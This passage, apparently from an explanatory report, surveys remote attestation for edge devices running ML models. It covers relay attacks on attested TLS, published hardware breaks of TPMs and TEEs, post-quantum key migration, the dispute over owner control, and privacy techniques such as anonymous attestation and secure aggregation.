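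Sending the counts themselves may reveal something about the picture or the model. In VERA, the device instead commits to a count, which means sending a scrambled version that it can't later change, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number is within the normal range. Suppose that range is 40,000 to 46,000 and the true count is 43,100. A common kind of range proof shows that two differences, 43,100 − 40,000 and 46,000 − 43,100, can each be written in 13 binary digits, without revealing either. For a count of 50,000, the second difference would be negative. In the arithmetic these proofs use, a negative number wraps around to a very large one that doesn't fit in 13 digits, so the proof would fail.

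This takes much less work than proving the whole inference. Chatterjee and colleagues tested VERA against several attacks using two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects). They report that verification adds milliseconds. Producing the proofs takes longer, but the device can spread that work over a batch of images.

A range proof covers only the number the device committed to. Compromised software could commit to 43,100 without reading the counter, so an operator would still need attestation of the program that reads it. VERA also does not help against the screen in front of the lens, because a video of an empty shop is ordinary input for the model. VERA would be most useful on a device whose software the owner can attest but whose inputs anyone can influence.

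### When one machine vouches for another

An intruder could steal a healthy camera, keep it running, and connect a laptop to the company's service in its place. When the service sends the laptop a nonce, the laptop forwards it to the stolen camera, whose TPM signs a quote, and passes the quote back. The service accepts the quote because the measurements are right, the nonce is fresh, and the key is on the company's list of 10,000 devices. It then accepts false visitor counts from the laptop.

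This is a relay attack, which is an old problem. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that a compromised machine could present the properties of another machine the attacker controls as its own. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the two ends exchange messages to agree on secret keys, and normally at least the server proves its identity with a certificate.

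Tying each quote to a single TLS connection prevents this relay. After the TLS handshake, both ends can calculate an exporter, a value derived from secrets that only they share. The camera puts a hash of the exporter and the nonce into the quote's extra-data field, and the service compares it with the hash it calculates itself. The stolen camera's connection to the laptop has a different exporter from the laptop's connection to the service, so a relayed quote doesn't match. This works only if the camera's software calculates the exporter from its own connection. If it will sign any value sent to it in a message, the laptop can send the exporter it shares with the service.

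In most published designs the attested machine is a server, but a camera that sends reports is usually the client. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses attestation of the client. In its design, the program in the TEE can't directly contact the attestation service on its own machine, so requests and evidence pass through an ordinary application that may be compromised. The protocol therefore aims to detect replayed, altered and relayed evidence.

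### The flaw found in 2026

Many designs place the attestation evidence inside the handshake so that the client knows what it is talking to before it sends anything. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report that this does not prevent relay attacks. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, to examine seven ways of tying evidence to a connection: two kinds of nonce, the server's public key, an exporter available early in the handshake, and three combinations of these. They found a relay attack on all seven.

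This is largely because the server produces its evidence before the keys that will encrypt the application's data exist, so the evidence can't include anything derived from them. Whoever is at the other end of the handshake can see the nonces and public keys, and in an ordinary connection the early exporter contains no secret either.

The flaw's severity depends on what the attacker already has. Tying evidence to the server's public key stops an attacker who lacks the matching private key. Such designs must also assume that the private key does not leak, according to Sardar (2026) in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in the product Cocos AI, likewise describes an attacker who extracts the short-lived TLS key.

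Software inside the TEE usually generates this key and keeps it in memory, with weaker hardware protection than the key that signs the evidence. Extracting it is difficult, but even a brief leak would let an attacker continue on another machine, with evidence that still looks valid. Sardar and colleagues add that bad random numbers could make the key guessable, and mention some AMD processors that returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. They do not claim that this broke any particular product.

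They first told a vendor in October 2025, and the official record appeared in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In July the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its demonstration software, and a proposed IETF standard was withdrawn. In September Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable. Meta's service had passed a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which, according to Sardar, had not used formal methods.

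Sardar and colleagues want developers to abandon attestation during the handshake, citing 14 published advisories. That count makes the problem look broader than it is, because three are the same Cocos AI flaw listed in three databases and one concerns software images that a policy check failed to detect.

Cocos AI accepted the finding. Oina and Miladinovic explain in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that version 0.9.0 requests evidence after the handshake, and that this evidence includes a hash of the server's public key and an exporter calculated with the client's nonce. They say an attacker then can't use a stolen private key for a relay. The new design still depends on the client checking the evidence carefully. In August, Cocos AI published another advisory, for a client that could accept evidence with an empty binding field.

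In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) responds for Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software. Van Lare objects to headlines that suggest the whole technology is broken, arguing that the hardware and the evidence it signs are sound and only the link between that evidence and the connection fails. Coverage such as SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* blurs this distinction. Anjuna's alternative is to attest each machine first, give a shared secret only to those that pass, and build the connection from that secret, so that a machine that never passed cannot connect. But this secret is also held in a TEE's memory, so an attacker who can extract a TLS key might extract it too.

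The MITRE draft is also affected, because its basic requirement ties evidence to the TLS public key, which is safe only while the private key stays secret. It offers exporters as an optional stronger level, requires implementers to disclose when the attestation happens, and notes that researchers have proved that attestation after the handshake is secure against relays. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls binding to the server's certificate robust, which is true only while the private key stays secret. It also proposes proving that the attested machine belongs to an organisation that can keep attackers away from its hardware, which suits data centres better than shops.

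Sardar, Moustafa and Aura had earlier described a related problem, the diversion attack, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. The attacker redirects a connection to another machine that runs the approved software, perhaps one in the attacker's own building. The evidence correctly describes the machine that receives the data, but the connection was meant for a different one. *Separate but Together* (2025) keeps the two kinds of assurance independent, so the certificate still identifies the server if attestation fails, and attestation still verifies the software if someone steals the certificate's key.

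If attestation waits until the TLS handshake is over, the connection is briefly open before the client has verified the server, and the client must not send anything sensitive during that time. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes *TLSLatch*, a system that enforces this with a gate on the client. The gate lets the first handshake message through, holds everything the client sends after that while it checks the server's evidence, and drops the held messages if the check fails. The server's TLS messages stay the same.

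Two common networking practices would interfere with session binding on the shop cameras. To save data, a camera may resume an earlier TLS session instead of performing a full handshake, which means relying on old evidence. Spina and colleagues suggest allowing resumption for no longer than one checking interval. Some shops or cloud services also decrypt traffic at a firewall or load balancer and encrypt it again. The camera and the verifier are then on two different connections, so their exporter values differ and even an uncompromised camera fails the check. The company can use equipment that forwards the traffic without decrypting it, or set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and tie the evidence to the inner one.

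## What must be true for these guarantees to hold, and where have they failed?

Attestation assumes that the device's signing key has stayed secret. An intruder who has copied a camera's key can make up any evidence on a laptop, sign it and pass the checks described so far, without relaying quotes from a stolen camera. Attestation also depends on assumptions about the chip, its maker and the company's own servers.

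### Six assumptions

The table lists the assumptions from deepest to shallowest. A relying party, such as the service that hands out the model key, usually cannot test them.

| Assumption | What the relying party wrongly believes if it fails |
|---|---|
| Device keys stay secret | The evidence came from this camera, when anyone with a copy of the key could have signed it |
| The manufacturer certifies only genuine devices | A program imitating a camera, or a chip with no protection, is a real camera |
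| Isolation holds | Only the protected code can read the keys or change the results |
| Trusted code has no exploitable bug | Firmware with the right hash does only what its maker intended |
| Reference values are right | Approved software is safe, when the list includes a flawed or poisoned version |
| The verifier is honest and available | A pass reflects a real and recent comparison |

A leaked signing key is harder to recover from than a wrong reference value. If a reference value is wrong, the cameras' signed logs are still accurate, so the company can correct its list and recheck the old logs. If a camera's signing key has leaked, the company can't tell that camera's real logs from forged ones, and it may not know when the leak happened.

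One failure can also cause another. Isolation protects the keys, so researchers who break the isolation can usually read the keys as well.

### AMD's firmware TPMs

A firmware TPM is only as secure as the TEE it runs in. On AMD processors that TEE is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside the main chip. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (*faulTPM*, 2023) broke the Secure Processor's isolation and read the complete internal state of the firmware TPM. This gave them access to any key the TPM stored or had sealed, including keys it was supposed to release only when its registers held approved values.

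The attack took two to three hours with the machine and less than $200 of equipment, and it succeeded on three systems from two chip generations. The extracted secret is different in every chip and never changes, so an attacker who came back to the same machine would need only about 15 minutes. The long first step could also happen before the machine reaches its owner, such as in a warehouse or an installer's van in the case of the shop cameras.

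Jacob and colleagues mainly tested BitLocker, and they decrypted a disk whose key only the TPM protected. If the TPM is broken, adding a PIN helps only as much as the PIN is hard to guess. They estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN would take half a second on a broken firmware TPM, compared with 3.5 days on a separate TPM chip, which limits the number of guesses. A camera in a shop has nobody to type a PIN when it starts, so its sealed keys depend on the TPM alone.

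AMD's August 2023 bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, rates the attack's severity as high and lists processors from three generations, Zen 1 to Zen 3. AMD said that the attack works only on individual machines with prolonged physical access, and that its protection model for these products does not include physical attacks. It offered no patch of its own but suggested that computer makers look into a mitigation for systems with a separate security controller. Jacob and colleagues explain that a real fix requires changing the hardware or its read-only startup code, so it could come only with a new generation of chips.

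The shop cameras' Jetson modules have Arm processors, so this result does not apply to them directly. But *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) is a case study of the same class of physical attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, the chip in the older Jetson TX2.

### TrustZone on microcontrollers

Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023), in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, broke the isolation of TrustZone-M on microcontrollers. They used software in the normal world to read secure memory on NXP's LPC55S and RT600 series, even though these chips had countermeasures against this type of attack. They report that a simpler version of the attack works on the STM32L5 and Atmel's SAML11. The attacker needs physical access and has to make small changes to the circuit board. Finding a working attack took about a day on average.

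NXP acknowledged the findings and began working with the researchers on a patch. VECODI depends on the same kind of isolation, and its designers did not consider attackers who tamper with hardware. If a chip has this weakness, a verifier could accept a signed visitor count that no model produced.

More recently, Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *M-Step*, recovered complete RSA signing keys from the secure world without physical access to the device. They used only software running outside the secure world, and exploited previously unknown flaws in the latest version of Mbed TLS, Arm's cryptography library. Unlike a flaw in the chip itself, a flaw in a library can be fixed with an update. Until a device is updated, an intruder who has taken over its ordinary software through the network might be able to copy its key, and could repeat this on every device with the same library.

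The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists several ways TrustZone has failed on larger Arm processors: programming errors, leaks through the processor's caches, and software that deliberately causes hardware errors. The survey also notes that TrustZone, unlike Intel's SGX, has no built-in memory encryption, so a device maker who wants it has to add it.

### A bug in the TPM's own code

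A TPM can also fail because of a programming mistake. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*, published in June 2025, describes a flaw that AMD's firmware TPM inherited from the Trusted Computing Group's sample code. An attacker without physical access could use an ordinary program on the machine to read sensitive data from the TPM or stop it from working. The flaw was rated 6.6 out of 10 for severity.

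AMD did fix this flaw. The affected products included seven families of embedded processors, which device makers build into their own equipment. AMD sent those makers the corrected firmware between December 2024 and July 2025, and for four of the seven families the fix came after the public announcement. Each maker then had to prepare an update for its own boards.

In the meantime, a device with the flawed firmware had the hash its maker had approved, so it would pass attestation unless the operator removed that hash from its list.

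### Signing keys from server processors

In autumn 2025, a US research team and a European one independently published attacks on server TEEs, WireTap and Battering RAM, within days of each other (Kaspersky, *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*). Both attacks target the connection between the processor and its memory. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the hardware at $50 to $1,000.

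The WireTap team extracted the key that an Intel server uses to sign its SGX evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes and that Intel's verification software accepted evidence forged with the key. The team used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and the network sent it a secret seed meant only for trusted machines.

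A third attack, TEE.fail, followed in October. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, it also requires physical access. It affects newer DDR5 memory and the TEEs that protect whole virtual machines, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The Intel machines were fully up to date and had the best attestation status. With the stolen keys, the researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any protected area.

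Intel and AMD both declined to change their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks such as TEE.fail are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel lists Xeon 6 and the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable as the server chips that TEE.fail affects, and the third generation of Xeon Scalable as the target of the two earlier attacks.

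Shop cameras do not contain these chips, but their verifier or key service may run on a server that does. An attacker who extracted that server's key could impersonate the server and receive a camera's data, even if the camera checks the server's evidence before sending. PAL\*M's signed statements rely on the same kind of Intel server.

### Leaked Android keys

Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch attestation key from Google on each phone in the factory. Many phones share each key, so anyone with a leaked copy can make another machine look like a genuine phone from that batch without holding one of the phones.

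Google responds by revoking the key, but honest owners' phones can then no longer prove that they are genuine, so they lose services such as digital car keys, according to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*. Revocation also takes time. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes the leaks as a reliability problem because some devices can produce evidence that looks valid until their keys are revoked.

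Google therefore made Remote Key Provisioning compulsory in Android 13. Phones with this system get their certificates online, so Google can restore trust in a phone after fixing a flaw. Phone makers no longer handle private attestation keys in the factory, as the security company Venafi explains. This makes a leaked key file less useful, but older phones still have their factory keys.

The security company Licel wrote in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) that leaked keys were still passing Google's checks in August. It says it spots maliciously used keys two months earlier on average. Licel sells a product that detects these keys, so the figure is partly promotional, but some delay is inevitable because someone has to discover a leak before revoking the key.

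The relying party must also verify the attestation correctly. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, services should check every signature in the certificate chain, look up each key in the revocation list, and confirm that the chain ends in Google's root key. Google introduced a new root key in February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning began using only the new root on 10 April, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* After that, a service that had not added the new root would have rejected healthy phones.

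### Why physical access matters more at the edge

In a data centre, an attacker has to get past guards, locked cages and access logs to reach a machine. The shop company's cameras hang on the walls of 10,000 shops, where staff, cleaners and contractors can reach them and a thief can take one home. The franchisee who owns the camera can legally open it. Jacob and colleagues needed two or three hours for their attack, which is less time than a shop is closed overnight.

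Attestation would reveal little about such a visit. The camera would stop reporting for a few hours, as it would in a power cut, then restart with its approved software and genuine key and pass every check, even though the attacker now had a copy of the key. A rule that treats missed reports as a failure would block the camera only until its next successful check.

Chip makers have reasons for excluding physical attacks. A remote flaw can expose a whole fleet in a day, but a physical attacker has to work on one machine at a time, as AMD points out. Protecting a chip against someone with laboratory equipment also costs money, and a cloud company that already pays for guards has less reason to buy that protection.

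Jacob and colleagues object that the excluded attacker is the one many buyers worry about. BitLocker exists to protect lost and stolen computers, and Microsoft's description of a determined attacker includes someone who "will open the case, will solder". Windows users therefore rely on a TPM to stop an attacker whom the chip's maker does not claim to defend against.

The WireTap team recommends that networks require separate permission before a machine can join as a trusted member. The Ethereum forum post calls this an argument against any TEE network open to everyone, because the machine's owner may also be the attacker. The company's list of its own camera keys keeps out strangers but not a franchisee, whose camera is on the list.

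For edge devices, the critics have the stronger case. Attackers with physical access are an ordinary risk there, and an operator who ignores them overlooks one of the likeliest serious threats. Vendors openly state which attacks they exclude, but in bulletins that key services don't process. The attestation result is the same whether a server is in a guarded building or someone's garage, so the operator has to keep its own record of where each device is and who can reach it.

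### Defences and their limits

A discrete TPM, which is a separate chip, has some built-in resistance to tampering, and Jacob and colleagues describe it as the type that experts consider most secure. But it communicates with the processor over wires on the circuit board, and researchers have eavesdropped on those wires to get disk encryption keys. The attestation key never leaves the chip, so on a shop camera a discrete TPM would protect the camera's identity better than it would protect a sealed model key. TPM 2.0 supports encrypting this traffic, but only if the software uses that feature.

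**Tamper detection.** A switch inside the camera can erase the keys when someone opens the case. The switch needs a battery to work while the camera is unplugged, and a repair technician or a hard knock can set it off by accident. If 1% of the cameras had a false alarm each year, the company would have to re-enrol 100 cameras a year. Some chips also have circuits that can detect electrical interference. Intel added such circuits to the part of its processors that runs its firmware TPM. The NXP result shows that these protections can fail too. Jacob and colleagues expect that hiding a board's wiring would only delay an attacker.

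If every camera has its own key, breaking one camera doesn't help an attacker break the next. At two and a half hours each, extracting the keys of all 10,000 cameras would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. But every camera holds the same detector, so an attacker who wants to copy the weights needs to break only one camera.

The company can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft. Report counters can help detect it, because if the real camera and the thief's laptop both send reports signed with the same key, their counters will soon clash. If the thief keeps the real camera offline, there will be no clash. On the affected AMD chips, enrolling the device again would not help because the attacker still knows the chip's permanent secret, so the company would have to replace the processor.

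None of these defences makes it safe to put a highly valuable model on a camera that anyone can reach. The company could instead store a less valuable model on the device, or send difficult images to a server it controls.

### Keys that have to last ten years

A camera that the company installs in December 2026 may still be running at the end of 2036. Its chip probably contains two kinds of fixed key. One is the device's own private key, such as a TPM's endorsement key. The other is the maker's public key, or a hash of it, which the chip keeps in read-only memory and uses to check the signature on its startup software.

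Many of these keys use elliptic-curve cryptography, which keeps keys and signatures short. Anyone who can solve the underlying mathematical problem can calculate a private key from its public key, and a large enough quantum computer could do so.

This would remove the need for physical access. A remote attacker could take a camera's public key from its certificate, calculate the private key and sign false evidence. Doing the same with the maker's key would be worse, because the attacker could sign startup software that every camera of that type would accept. The hashes in the measurement chain would still work, but nobody could rely on the signatures over them.

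On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. US agencies said in a joint statement the same day that these discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

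The agencies did not name the weakened algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the common P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The inference rests on the NSA's list of algorithms to look for, which includes those curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Valsorda calls the post hastily drafted, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away from P-256. An operator whose cameras have P-256 keys should plan as if Valsorda is right.

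**Are the replacements safe?** ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, relies on lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum method, found by one of its Claude models, for solving some lattice problems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes the standards use, the method needs far more computing power than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The panel said improvements to the method could change this assessment.

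In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, starting with the systems most at risk, and called for a new estimate of how long the older algorithms will remain safe. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish an earlier retirement schedule but has not given dates. The present US deadline for signatures on the most important federal systems is the end of 2031, and Britain's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations finish the move by 2035. The shop cameras would still be in use after both dates.

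A software update can change how a camera encrypts its connections. The company should make this change first, because an intruder may be recording traffic now to decrypt later, including any model keys it contains. An update can also give the camera's reporting program an ML-DSA key. But if the TPM still certifies that key with an elliptic-curve signature, an attacker who breaks the elliptic-curve key can certify a key of their own. Valsorda writes that authentication in general is secure only when no vulnerable starting point remains.

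The company could deal with this by enrolling a new ML-DSA key for each camera now, while the old keys are probably still secure, and later rejecting anything that depends on the old keys. The TPM could seal the new private key using symmetric encryption, which quantum computers threaten much less. But unlike an attestation key, the new key would be in the camera's ordinary memory while in use, where an intruder could copy it.

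DICE devices are easier to upgrade, because new first-layer software could derive an ML-DSA key from the same fixed secret. The maker would have to certify the new key before the operator enrolled the device again. This works only if the read-only code that checks the new software does not depend on a broken signature scheme.

Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while ML-DSA signatures range from 2,420 bytes to 4,627 bytes for the strongest version, which the NSA requires for national security systems. The pair of tokens from the Brussels microcontroller test totals 1,084 bytes. If their two signatures now take 64 bytes each, switching to the smallest ML-DSA version would increase the total to about 5,800 bytes. A camera on a mobile link can handle this easily, but a battery-powered sensor with a slow radio may not.

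The NSA warns that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and advises buyers to plan for replacing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency also wants new equipment to have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that systems that can't be upgraded should be isolated and monitored. For the shop company, this could mean putting old cameras on a separate network and no longer sending them new models.

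For cameras it has yet to buy, the company can ask for a chip that checks its startup software with a post-quantum signature. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, is a reasonable choice for this signature, whose key is the only one that can't be changed while the camera is installed. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions instead of lattices, so Anthropic's method does not affect it. Its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, but the size matters little because a camera checks its startup software only when it restarts.

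## Who gets to see the data, and who can refuse?

Shoppers, staff and franchisees may have different interests from the camera company. Detailed telemetry from a camera describes the people in front of it, and telemetry from a phone or heart monitor describes its owner. Attestation gives power to whoever keeps the list of approved software, because a service can then refuse a device that its owner has deliberately modified.

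### When the owner looks like an intruder

A franchisee who installs her own software on a camera she paid for fails attestation just as an intruder would. Critics of trusted computing, the industry's name for TPMs and the methods that rely on them, have objected to this for more than twenty years. The best known is Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, who calls it "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, a 2002 essay with later additions.

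Stallman describes a computer that contains keys its owner cannot read. Programs can use those keys to control which other programs may run and who may open a file. They can also download new rules over the internet at any time, so companies can tighten the rules after people have come to depend on the product. He gives the example of a boss who orders staff by email to shred audit documents. If only the company's computers can open the email, nobody can show it to a reporter. GPG, a free encryption program, does let the person who decrypts a message copy it and pass it on.

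Stallman accepts that the technology has harmless uses, such as detecting a secret change to one's own computer, but considers them minor compared with the loss of control. In 2015 he judged the TPMs in PCs harmless, because companies had failed to use them to restrict copying. He changed his mind in 2022, because TPM 2.0 supports remote attestation and Google was already checking Android phones in a similar way.

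Defenders of remote attestation argue that a check the owner can falsify is useless to everyone else. Some critics proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner at the keyboard make the computer attest to software it was not running. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused to build it. With an override, a game server could not exclude cheats, and a model provider could not tell whether a camera would protect the model's weights. Defenders hold that the party taking the risk may set conditions, and that the owner is free to decline them and run something else.

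The disagreement is largely about whether people can really decline. The franchisee probably can. If the camera uses measured boot alone, she can run any software she likes and loses only the company's detector. If the maker has locked secure boot to its own signing key, she cannot change the software. A phone owner may be free to install another operating system but still have little choice if the bank then refuses to deal with the phone.

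### Phones that banking apps turn away

GrapheneOS is a version of Android that independent developers have modified for security and privacy. Many banking and government apps will not run on it, because they use Google's Play Integrity service to check that a phone is genuine and runs software Google has certified. According to Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?*, these checks are meant to fight fraud. Banks have reason to worry, since malware with full control of a phone could change a payment as the customer makes it.

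The developers of GrapheneOS say their system is far more secure than the ones Google allows. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* quotes them as saying that attestation checks will "increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition". Google had not replied publicly when the article appeared. The checks have also spread beyond banks. Antipov (2026), in *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту* ("GrapheneOS calls for a revolt"), reports that Volkswagen owners with GrapheneOS phones lost remote access to their cars, and that the developers urged them to leave one-star reviews.

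GrapheneOS does not object to attestation itself. Its developers would rather have apps use Android's hardware attestation, which their system fully supports, according to It's FOSS's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, published in November 2026. An app's developer would receive the phone's signed evidence and compare it with their own list, which could include GrapheneOS, instead of relying on the list Google keeps for Play Integrity.

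That arrangement is better in principle, because each bank would be responsible for its own refusals. But each bank would have to maintain the list, and most would probably rather get one answer from Google. The phone maker Volla and several partners propose an open-source alternative called UnifiedAttestation, whose members would certify one another's phones and operating systems. GrapheneOS opposes it too, arguing that no group of phone makers should decide which rival systems an app accepts.

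The leaked Android keys weaken the banks' case. GrapheneOS does not try to fake certification, so its users fail the check, while a fraudster with a leaked key can pass until Google revokes it.

### Which party sees which evidence

The evidence can be sensitive, since a list of the programs on a phone may include a pregnancy tracker or a dating app. In MITRE's draft framework for continuous attestation, Spina and colleagues list what each of four parties may see. The table gives the main entries.

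| Evidence | Cloud provider | Customer who rents the machine | Application operator | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hardware report | Full | Full | Full | Through the connection |
| Firmware version | Full | Full | Full | Summary |
| Hash of the system image | No | Full | Full | No |
| Startup measurements | No | Partly | Full | No |
| Program activity and kernel checks | No | No | Full | No |
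| Overall verdict | No | Signed verdict | Signed verdict | Through the connection or a status query |

The cloud provider sees the least about the software, since TEEs exist partly to keep it out. All four parties get the same verdict and differ only in how much of the reasoning behind it they can see. On the shop cameras, the company would be the application operator, and the franchisee's role would be closest to that of the customer who rents the machine. She could confirm that her camera was genuine and had passed, but could not see what the company's programs were doing on it. Stallman would probably consider this an example of what he warned about.

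Only signed verdicts leave the protected area, so the operator probably cannot see all program activity without looking from inside that area.

In the end user's column, attestation works in the other direction. Someone about to send medical records to an AI service can first check that the service runs in a genuine TEE. Spina and colleagues suggest that end users should by default accept only evidence that does not depend on the cloud provider, because they did not choose that provider. Stallman's objection does not apply here, because the customer is checking the company's machine.

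The table covers only evidence about software, not pictures, visitor counts or other data about the people a device observes.

### Proving a device is genuine without identifying it

A TPM's endorsement key is unique and permanent, so services that see it could compare records and track the device across all of them. A permanent identifier is useful to the shop company, which wants to know which camera is reporting, but it is a privacy problem for the owner of a heart monitor that has to prove to several research projects that it is genuine.

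If every device had the same key, nobody could tell them apart, but an attacker who extracted the key from one device could impersonate them all. Older Android phones, which share a key within each batch, have this weakness on a smaller scale. The authority that issues certificates for attestation keys can hide a device's endorsement key from services, but it has to be available whenever a device needs a new certificate, and if it shares its records with a service, the two can identify the device.

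Direct anonymous attestation avoids both problems, in two steps:

1. An issuer, such as the chip maker, checks the device once and gives it a credential tied to a secret that only its TPM knows.
2. Each time the device attests, it adds a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential. The service learns that a genuine device signed the evidence, but not which one.

A service may still want to recognise a returning device, for example to notice one that sends thousands of requests. The device can then calculate a pseudonym from its secret, s, and a number derived from the service's name, B:

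pseudonym = B^s mod p

where p is a prime number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Suppose p is 23 and the secret is 6. For a service whose number is 5, the pseudonym is 8, because 5^6 = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. For a service whose number is 7, it is 4. Each service sees the same pseudonym on every visit, but two services can't match theirs. With numbers this small anyone could find the secret by trial, so real schemes use far larger ones, or elliptic curves.

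Pseudonyms also help with stolen keys. If someone publishes a secret extracted from a device, each service can calculate the matching pseudonym and block it. A service that does not use pseudonyms gives honest owners more anonymity, but a thief who keeps a stolen secret private can then use it to pass off any number of fake devices as genuine without anyone noticing.

The method hides only the device's identity. If just one phone in a town runs a particular combination of software versions, its measurements still identify it. Its internet address may identify it too. TPM 2.0's version uses elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer would be able to break it. The designs, including the original from 2004, have also needed repairs.

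### Measuring a fault without knowing who has it

Anonymous attestation evidence does little for privacy if the telemetry that follows it exposes the owner. If a bug in a language model app affects only phones whose owners use a screen reader, an ordinary bug report would reveal that the owner probably has impaired sight.

Randomised response lets the company measure how common the bug is without this disclosure. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports truthfully whether it has the bug. If tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Each report is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and anyone whose phone reported "yes" can plausibly say the coin caused it.

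About 375 of the 500 affected phones will report "yes", and so will about 2,375 of the other 9,500. That makes 2,750, or 27.5%. The company knows the odds of the coin, so it can work back to the share of phones with the bug, f:

share of "yes" = 3/4 × f + 1/4 × (1 − f) = 1/4 + f/2

f = 2 × (0.275 − 0.25) = 0.05

The estimate is right on average but less precise than a count of truthful reports. Its standard error is 2 × √(0.275 × 0.725 / 10,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. With truthful reports it would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 points. The company's 95% confidence interval for the share of phones with the bug would therefore be about 3.2% to 6.8%, instead of 4.6% to 5.4%.

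This is accurate enough to follow a trend across a fleet, where a jump from 5% to 12% would be obvious, but it works less well for small groups. In the earlier example of a firmware update, 12% of the 500 updated cameras showed unusual confidence, compared with 2% of the rest. With randomised reports, the standard error for the 500 would be about 4 percentage points, so the 10-point difference would only just stand out.

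Randomised response cannot identify which devices are faulty. A phone that reports "yes" has only a 14% chance of having the bug (375 out of 2,750). If one more phone develops the bug, the expected number of "yes" reports rises by 0.5, while chance alone moves the total by about 45. A company should use ordinary reports for faults such as a blocked camera fan, because it needs to know which camera to send a technician to and the reports reveal nothing about shoppers.

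Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If a phone tossed new coins every day for a month, it would report "yes" on about 22 days if it had the bug and about 8 if it did not, so the company could easily tell the two apart. The phone should therefore keep sending its first random answer until its condition changes.

**Secure aggregation** gives the exact total without revealing any single answer. Each phone splits its answer into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers run by separate organisations. The two numbers add up to the answer, counting only the last two digits. For example, three phones with the answers 1, 0 and 1 might send 37, 82 and 55 to the first server and 64, 18 and 46 to the second. The servers' sums end in 74 and 28, which add up to 102, so the total is 2.

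| Phone | Answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 55 | 46 |
| Total (last two digits) | | 74 | 28 |

Each server publishes only its total. The two totals add up to 102, whose last two digits are 02, so two phones have the bug. Neither server can learn anything about a phone from its own column.

The IETF's working group on privacy-preserving measurement is developing a standard called the Distributed Aggregation Protocol. Each device proves to the servers that its hidden answer is a permitted value, such as 0 or 1, so a broken or dishonest device cannot add a million to the total. A dishonest device can still send a 1 when the truth is 0. Direct anonymous attestation could reduce that risk by showing that each report came from approved software on a genuine device.

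Secure aggregation no longer hides individual answers if the two servers pool their shares. Exact totals can also expose a single phone. If the company requests the total for 1,000 phones and then for 999 of them, the difference is the remaining phone's answer. The servers can refuse to report on small groups and add a little random noise to each total, far less than randomised response needs.

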